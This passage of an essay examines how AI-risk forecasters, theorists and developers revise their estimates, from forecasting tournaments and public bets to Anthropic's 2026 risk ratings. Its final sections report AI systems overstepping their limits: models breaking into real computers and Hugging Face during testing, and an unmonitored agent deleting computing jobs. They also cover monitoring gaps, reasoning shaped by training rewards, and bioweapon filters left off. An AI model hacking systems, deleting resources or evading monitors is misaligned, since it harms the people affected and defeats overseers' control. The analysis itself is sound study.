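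Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One lost motivation because everything took so long. Replies often took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten the question. Another doubted that long comment threads could replace a conversation. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. About 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the specialists who finished may not have been typical of those who started.

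Some of the estimates may also have depended on the format in which people were asked to answer. When the institute surveyed members of the public, people asked for odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they were used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the sixfold gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

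### A smaller and more intensive attempt

Better discussion should have helped if thin discussion had been the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at better discussion in April and May 2023, with only 22 people. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants, all specialists, were "concerned" about AI. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the participants' estimates don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

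For eight weeks, the sceptics and concerned participants read, forecast, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years, while the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

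The drop from 25% to 20% partly reflects events that occurred during the debate, rather than the sceptics' arguments. In "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (Risk Analysis, December 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

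Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. They also agreed on some large questions. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including mass death and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a long chain of theoretical steps is a poor guide to the future. The concerned group thought first of the animals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived.

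Unlike the participants in this adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree about a psychological effect have the advantage of being able to run an experiment and look at the result. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% gave an answer the paper classed as complicated. None said the results had favoured their opponent more, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

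These are self-reports of open-mindedness, and all respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished. Some had good reasons to keep their views, since results often supported each side under different conditions. Still, it would be surprising if the evidence had gone against none of them. People apparently find it hard to admit that the evidence went against them even when they helped design the test, so it isn't remarkable that eight weeks of discussion about the year 2100 changed little.

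### What a crux is worth

The 22 participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that leading systems could autonomously copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

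A positive answer would make the sceptics far more worried. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. The law of total probability connects these numbers:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

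For a sceptic, this means 0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × P(catastrophe if no), so her estimate after a negative answer should be about 0.091%. She expects a 1% chance of rising by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of falling by about 0.009. The average size of her change is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.018 percentage points

She can therefore truthfully say that a positive answer would make her ten times as worried, and still expect to hold almost the same view in 2030. The tenfold increase is consistent with her present estimate only if she thinks a positive answer is unlikely. If a positive answer would raise her estimate to 1%, and she gave it a 50% chance, her present estimate would have to be at least 0.5%, so a positive answer could at most double it.

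The institute also gives an example of a more informative question. A concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. The other answer would raise it to 29.7%. On average, her estimate would change by about 7.5 percentage points, far more than the sceptic's. The institute found that at least half the participants in each group had some question that was at least 5–10% as informative to them as being told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

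However, a question can inform each side without bringing them closer together. The institute calculated that the METR question would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. The sceptics wouldn't go much above 1% even after a positive answer, so most of that narrowing would have to come from concerned participants lowering their estimates after a negative one. After a positive answer, the concerned participants might raise their estimates by more than the sceptics, which would widen the gap.

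A forecasting question also has to be clear enough for someone to determine the answer. A reader of the institute's summary asked what "avoid being deactivated" would require. It could mean that an AI system rents computers from several cloud companies and restarts a copy whenever someone shuts one down, or that it breaks into secure computing centres, which is much harder. If people decide what the phrase means only after seeing the evidence, each side can choose the reading that lets it keep its estimate.

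Both groups also considered it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when something important has happened. Learning from colleagues in this way is sensible if they have each looked at the evidence separately. But if they are all waiting for each other, the group may keep an estimate that most of its members would have abandoned on their own.

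### The first answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

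Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
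| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the real figure is probably much lower, because any general advance in AI would have raised all four scores. Nor do these results show that specialists forecast better in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists did so by more. For example, the specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

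How much the AI results should raise an estimate of catastrophe depends on why the estimate was low. A superforecaster who thought AI was safe for now because powerful systems were many decades away should revise upwards, because the results weaken her reason. A superforecaster who expected powerful systems soon but thought people would control them has less reason to revise, because test scores provide little evidence about whether people will keep control.

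The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to identify whose long-term estimates to trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. This result doesn't support either side, and the test was weak because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Anyone who assumed that the world would stay much the same did well on those. Skill at such questions may have little to do with judging an unprecedented technology.

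More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. But the tournament can't show whether its participants have learned from being wrong, because they made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since begun to survey a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members forecast repeatedly.

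## Theorists' public predictions, bets and prizes

Theorists who write under their own names kept publishing after ChatGPT came out, and most of their earlier work is still online, so anyone can compare the two. Their main stake is their reputation, which may depend as much on looking consistent as on being right.

### An old argument and GPT-4

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, argues that AI systems much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. One of its older themes was that human values are complicated and a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong version of them would do terrible things. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was fairly good at working out what people meant.

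Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claimed that MIRI should now consider the problem easier than it once did. Barnett distinguished between a system that understands human values, a usable function that tells people how good an outcome is, and a system that cares about those values. He agreed that MIRI had always expected very capable systems to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He argued that MIRI had described building the function as hard, yet anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get roughly as sensible an answer as an average person would give.

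Yudkowsky and his colleagues Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares replied that Barnett had misread them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the hard part was getting values into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the rest of the machine. Barnett objected that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

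The original texts give each side some support. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a person in a wheelchair asks a device called an Outcome Pump to get his mother out of a burning building. The device gets her out by blowing up the building. The device has no mind, so the story is not a prediction about what an AI system would understand. The essay also mentions genies too weak to be dangerous, and GPT-4 could be one of those.

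Other texts support Barnett more. In the 2012 essay *Value is complex and fragile*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, warned that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do", which is a claim about knowledge. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. He said the critical work was designing a way for the system to learn values and making sure it then pursued them. Both sides can cite his 2016 paper on value learning, in which he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might not act on them, but also that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task".

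Barnett seems right that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious problem in its own right, though MIRI did expect a superintelligence to understand people, as it says. An older prediction failed. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, which implies that AI would master language shortly before it could take over. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such language ability so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. But their conclusion stayed the same, and in 2025 MIRI's *The Problem* still introduced AI as an extinction threat.

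### How much GPT-4's good sense should count

GPT-4's common sense is evidence about AI risk. One commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that people would have been more worried if GPT-4 had lacked common sense, so they should be a little less worried because it has some. How much less depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theorist puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, and thinks a GPT-4 with common sense was 85% likely if catastrophe is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Her estimate should fall to 78%. If she thinks the first figure was only 50%, her estimate should fall to 68%. Neither Barnett nor his critics had published such figures before 2023, so each side can now choose figures that favour its view.

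Barnett and Soares still disagree about whether human-level judgement would be good enough. Soares argued that a function for a superintelligence to maximise must stay reliable in situations far stranger than any ethical question that people have answered. He also estimated that the whole task of choosing what to aim for is less than 20% of the alignment problem, which limits how much progress on it could reassure him. Barnett asked for an example of something that people can do but AI models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that models trained only on data from 1990 or earlier wouldn't come up with the indirect ways of specifying values that Yudkowsky and others had proposed, but he said this was only loosely related to the ability in question. Another commenter proposed a more practical test, saying he would update his view if developers made language models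 that resisted jailbreaks without separate filters.

A year later, Barnett thought he had worded the post carelessly but hadn't changed his mind. Yudkowsky had added a note to his 2007 essay saying that people were misrepresenting it. One reader who reviewed the exchange admitted that he, too, probably forgets his old beliefs when it is convenient. Barnett's stakes have since changed, because in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI and would benefit if his optimism spread.

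Theorists can make this kind of revision more precisely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger lowered his estimate of the chance that training a system purely to predict text would produce an agent with goals of its own from 5–10% to 1–5%, because much larger models had remained predictors. Going from 7.5% to 3%, the midpoints of those ranges, implies that the evidence was about 2.6 times as likely if the threat is not real as if it is. Like MIRI, Hubinger says he never expected most of the trouble to come from this threat, so his overall view barely changed. But because he gave numbers for the part he revised, readers can see how far it moved.

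### The AI 2027 authors' changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. In April 2025, he, Eli Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. According to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was later.

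At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to press coverage of the change in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Their own medians had moved gradually, and to reduce confusion they made the model's website show results based on Kokotajlo's assumptions by default, instead of Lifland's. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about two years apart, so this switch could have made the displayed date jump even if neither man had changed his mind.

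In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group bases much of its forecast on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

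| What changed | Source of the change |
|---|---|
| Switch to a newer version of METR's measurements | Data and method |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Data |
| Doubling time of the horizon cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Mostly data, partly a new analysis of old results |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder, at 80% success, cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Assumption |

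A rough calculation separates the effects of the last two rows. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 of those doublings, which saves about six more months. By this arithmetic, roughly three-quarters of the shift comes from the faster trend. The group's actual model is more complicated, but Lifland's date moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's even though Lifland didn't lower the requirement, which also suggests that data accounts for most of the shift. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and outsiders can't check that impression as they can a doubling time.

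The group has also graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. Saying that a failed prediction was right but early is a standard excuse, but attaching a number makes it a new prediction that can fail. However, the group chose what to grade and did the grading itself, and a scenario can be right about benchmarks but wrong about the goals AI systems eventually have.

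In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and more confidence, because its authors had added forecasting methods that didn't depend on METR's horizon. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project wrote that a year of new data should be expected to reduce uncertainty but could easily increase it, especially if progress slowed and the possible dates spread over more years. Forecasters also sometimes revise without any new data. In the comments on the April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster corrected his own figures after thinking about them more carefully, and admitted that his views weren't very stable.

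Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later, giving reasons each time. They have considerable influence to lose, since their reputations are tied to AI 2027, a scenario with a year in its title, and AI Futures Project lists Senate testimony by Kokotajlo in September 2026. But their updates mostly concern when powerful AI will arrive, and someone can move that date by several years without reconsidering whether people could control such a system.

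### Sceptics with dated claims

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Doubting what these systems can do isn't the same as thinking AI is safe, and Marcus has often warned about harm from unreliable systems.

In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. GPT-4 could answer such questions about a year later. In 2023 he gave a more general argument. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

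(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 5,000-token answer would have a 0.7% chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't recover from one. In July 2025, AI systems wrote correct solutions to five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to reconcile with those assumptions unless the error rate is extremely small. LeCun didn't change his conclusion, and late that year he left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach, so he now has money as well as reputation at stake on language models being a dead end.

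In December 2022, before GPT-4's release, Marcus made seven predictions about it, including that it would make foolish errors, state falsehoods fluently and fall short of general intelligence. He was mostly right, but many people who expected rapid progress would have predicted the same, so his success is weak evidence against them. His later bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage is a better test. They listed ten demanding tasks, including writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage must be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

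In 2022 Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and needed to be combined with symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and computer code. In 2025 he argued that new systems had vindicated him because they ran code while solving problems. That is a fair reading of systems that use such tools. But according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI said that its olympiad system used only general-purpose techniques and no tools, so a defender of Marcus needs another explanation for that result. Like MIRI, both sceptics could keep their conclusions after losing a supporting argument, which may be reasonable when the conclusions have other support.

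### The olympiad bet

The same olympiad settled a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected progress to be more gradual and easier to foresee. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that observers should double their odds that his view was the better one, because he had given the event at least twice the probability. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about 0.13 bits, since a 92% chance of failure isn't much higher than 84%.

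Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano's 8% was close to the median specialist's forecast in the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was weak evidence about progress, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder. Christiano had also considered betting on whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he thought 4% likely. Yudkowsky would have lost that bet, since neither system solved the sixth problem.

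People can disagree about how even a precise bet settled. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet, a user asked who would decide the outcome if, for instance, nobody knew how much computing time a system had used. Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would work out from their own viewpoints how the bet had settled.

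Christiano also said beforehand how he would react to the result, which was more useful than giving odds. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. For his estimates to be consistent, the lack of a gold medal would have had to lower it to about 23.7%. Stating a reaction in advance makes it harder to dismiss the result later as uninformative.

### Betting on extinction

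Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if she wins, so the other party usually pays her in advance and she repays more if everyone survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

Ignoring interest, the terms favour Yudkowsky if he thinks the world has more than a 50% chance of ending by then. But he gets the money 13 years early. If he would otherwise value $100 now the same as $129 in 2030 (2% a year), the threshold falls to about 35%. It falls to zero at about 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 grows to $200 in 13 years.

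Paying in advance leaves some problems unsolved. Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to have the money in 2030, and Yudkowsky gains from being right only if he spends the money before extinction. An ordinary bank loan would serve Yudkowsky as well, because he wouldn't have to repay it after extinction either. Anyone who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation therefore has no financial reason to take the bet. Small probabilities of extinction also have little effect on the terms. A 5% chance over 13 years raises the fair interest rate by only 0.4 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary doubts about whether a friend will repay.

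The economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow applied the same reasoning to financial markets. People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If enough investors expected either outcome, long-term interest rates would rise. The three economists argued that rates were too low for investors in general to be expecting either outcome soon. Open Philanthropy lists the three among the winners of a contest for essays that might change its views on AI.

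### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The first large contest of this kind came from the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it published some of its estimates and offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that changed them. For example, it estimated that if advanced AI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, lose most of its future. An essay that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

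The Future Fund's prize terms defined in advance what counted as a revision, which almost nobody in this field does. The fund would judge whether its own views had changed, though it also planned to involve superforecasters. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the prizes were never awarded.

Open Philanthropy (2022) praised the fund's openness to criticism and announced a contest of its own the same month. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six essays on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. An essay could win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, for example by making her less certain, even if it didn't move an estimate past a set threshold.

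The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Readers noticed that the winning essays mostly argued that the risk was lower than Open Philanthropy thought, and one asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried. Open Philanthropy (2023) replied that its staff held a range of views and that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest had looked for the best challenges to those views, so the success of sceptical essays was unsurprising.

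That answer was candid but included no figures. The judges may have had good reason to change their views little, since they worked on AI grants and probably knew most of the arguments already. But they had also helped direct large sums based on the views that the essays challenged. Well-informed judges and stubborn ones would both be likely to change their views only slightly, and telling them apart would have required each judge to record an estimate before and after reading every essay.

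## How AI developers changed their risk estimates after tests and incidents

Open Philanthropy never published what its judges believed before and after reading the essays. Anthropic came closer with its own estimates. It rated the same four risks in February 2026 and again on 14 August, and between the two ratings it learned that its systems had broken into real computers. Anthropic assigned the ratings itself, three months before it sold shares to the public, and they are words rather than numbers, but readers can compare them line by line.

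### Four ratings, six months apart

Anthropic gave its February ratings in a summary table. thezvi gives the same August ratings as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later corrected one of the February ratings.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main reason for the change |
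|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low | Incidents in security tests |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Better models, and tests that no longer register improvement |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low but not negligible | A missing safeguard |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |

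In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research (the second row) "very low" in both its report's summary table and its overall assessment. According to rud.is, the rating stayed at "low" between February and August. This is an easy mistake to make, because the middle of the same chapter in the February report calls the risk "low for the time being". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes both phrases and treats "very low" as the conclusion. Three of the four ratings were therefore higher in August than in February, although rud.is counts only two.

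Automated research is a concern because AI systems could speed up science, including AI research itself, faster than anyone can handle. In February, Anthropic used a test on which a score below 0.6 would have shown that a model couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic then relied largely on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

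By August, Anthropic had a harder test, in which a model must find the cause of problems that the company's researchers had already solved. According to thezvi, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. The company also thought AI had made its research faster, though not yet twice as fast.

More capable models could explain the higher rating on their own, but Anthropic also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to Axios, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. When every recent model passes a test, a pass provides almost no evidence about whether a model is capable or very capable (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

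The rating for novel weapons stayed the same, but in August Anthropic supported it with numerical estimates. According to thezvi, it gave each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these ranges gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. thezvi reports totals of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

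thezvi thinks even the top of that range may be too low. A group that expected to succeed would be more likely to try, so the first two steps aren't independent, and a weapon can also escape by accident. The range matters for anyone tracking revisions, because its top is 400 times its bottom and the word "low" covers all of it. Anthropic could revise this estimate a hundredfold without changing the rating. "Low" can also describe a large expected loss. The February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A 0.2% yearly chance of losing that much, which is roughly the top of the range, amounts to $32 billion a year.

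### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk had hardly changed for a year. Bowman and colleagues rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February report used nearly the same words. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. In June, the company rated Mythos 5's alignment risk "very low". Two months later, it rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 "low". Model 2 is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so new models probably explain little of this change.

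Anthropic's rebuilt argument still came out at "very low", and the company raised the rating because the incidents had made it less sure of that argument. An increase in uncertainty can still be a real revision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If the company is 98% sure of the argument, its overall estimate should be

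0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the estimate should be

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% ≈ 0.6%

The argument's conclusion is still a risk of 0.1%, but the estimate has tripled. When an estimated risk is close to zero, doubt about the reasoning nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk can be much further above it than below it.

Anthropic had a decent reason to adjust its overall risk estimate without revising the individual claims behind it. According to rud.is, it hadn't yet seen the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the internet. Without them, it couldn't know which claims had failed. The company also deserves credit for including the incidents. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and Anthropic dates the disclosures to 30 July and 4 August, so it could have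 left the incidents for the next edition.

thezvi found a simpler problem, which is that the argument never supported "very low". One of its eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone corrupting a model's training data, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "low" was already the minimum before any allowance for uncertainty. He would lean towards "medium", and he also complains that nothing strictly defines the difference between these grades. Without definitions, nobody outside the company can say what would justify lowering the rating again.

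Anthropic also found problems with the quality of its evidence. It looks for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If training rewards depend on that reasoning, a model may learn to write whatever earns a reward, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic found that rewards had accidentally depended on the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had earlier believed that it had removed almost all such errors, but then it found more. Under Bayes' rule, people shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which they will next revise an estimate, so a company that keeps finding these errors should already assume that there are others.

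Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use is also limited. According to rud.is, the company checks a quarter of the potentially harmful actions taken through its most common coding tools, but only about 0.2% of other traffic in which a model uses tools. If a model misbehaved once in that other traffic, monitoring would have about a 99.8% chance of missing it. In one episode, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and the company found out because of the damage.

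Keeping the old rating was not clearly in Anthropic's interest. Raising it produced headlines about growing risk shortly before the share sale. But the incidents were already public, and members of Congress had raised the question of negligence in a letter to the company on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Repeating "very low" four days later might have lost the company more credibility than it preserved. The higher rating also did not commit Anthropic to any particular action. An honest assessor would therefore be likely to raise the rating slightly, but so would one who was mainly protecting the company's reputation.

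Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, had it review a draft of the report, and published the review. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, which suggests that it wasn't a formality. A model's account of an argument among the people who built it is weak evidence, though Anthropic accepted the review's criticisms as fair.

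### The filters that never ran

Anthropic changed its rating for known weapons because a safeguard had not been running everywhere the company thought it was. Since May 2025 its stronger models have had filters that block answers useful for making biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

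Anthropic's February report lists eight ways in which someone might get lasting help with a weapon, one of which the company blacked out. They include finding a jailbreak, buying one, misusing an exempted customer's account and stealing the model. The company has since written that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Its estimate had the form

total risk = risk through the listed routes + allowance for routes not on the list

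A wrong estimate is an error in the size of one of these terms, while a missing part is a route left off the list, which evidence about the other routes can't reveal. In February, Anthropic had more than 100 hackers a month trying to defeat its filters for prizes of up to $45,000, and contractors searching criminal forums. There had been no publicly known universal jailbreak for over six months. This was good evidence that the filters were strong, but it couldn't show whether another 50,000 people were using the models without filters.

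In a footnote to the February risk model, Anthropic said that it would treat a filter outage as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected outages to be rare. It missed the possibility of a channel where the filters had never been on. Anthropic also described its deliberate exemptions, which covered government users with security clearance, up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, and a few hundred others. The contractors outnumbered the exempted people outside government by about five to one.

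Anthropic then searched for harm by using a newer model, Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

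This is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming. Many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer. Their dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary red-teaming work. By the rule of thumb for quiet years, finding no problems in 30 transcripts means that up to about 10% of all the transcripts could still contain one.

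The gap closed in April, so that route adds nothing to the present risk, but its discovery still affects the second term of the formula. Anthropic wrote that finding this gap made it think other unknown gaps were more likely, and thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. Defenders of nuclear risk calculations avoided the same inference when they treated Fukushima as an exception.

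The corrected February rating is the clearest revision in either report because it covers the same models at the same date as the original rating, so only Anthropic's knowledge had changed. Other ratings rose partly because they covered new models.

Anthropic was freer to stay silent about this gap than about the hacking incidents. The filters had left no record, so outsiders would have had trouble discovering it, although a contractor might eventually have noticed and talked. Disclosure embarrassed Anthropic and made it easy for competitors to draw a favorable comparison. Silence would have left the public to bear the loss, and perhaps also the customers of other developers with the same fault. Anthropic says it hoped to prompt those developers to check. This is the best evidence in the two reports that a developer will sometimes revise its risk estimates against its immediate interest.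 The harm to Anthropic was limited, though, because the rating described a period that was already over, so correcting it delayed no product and required no new safeguard.

### OpenAI's unmonitored model

An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Without monitoring, OpenAI had no means of detecting that its estimate was too low.

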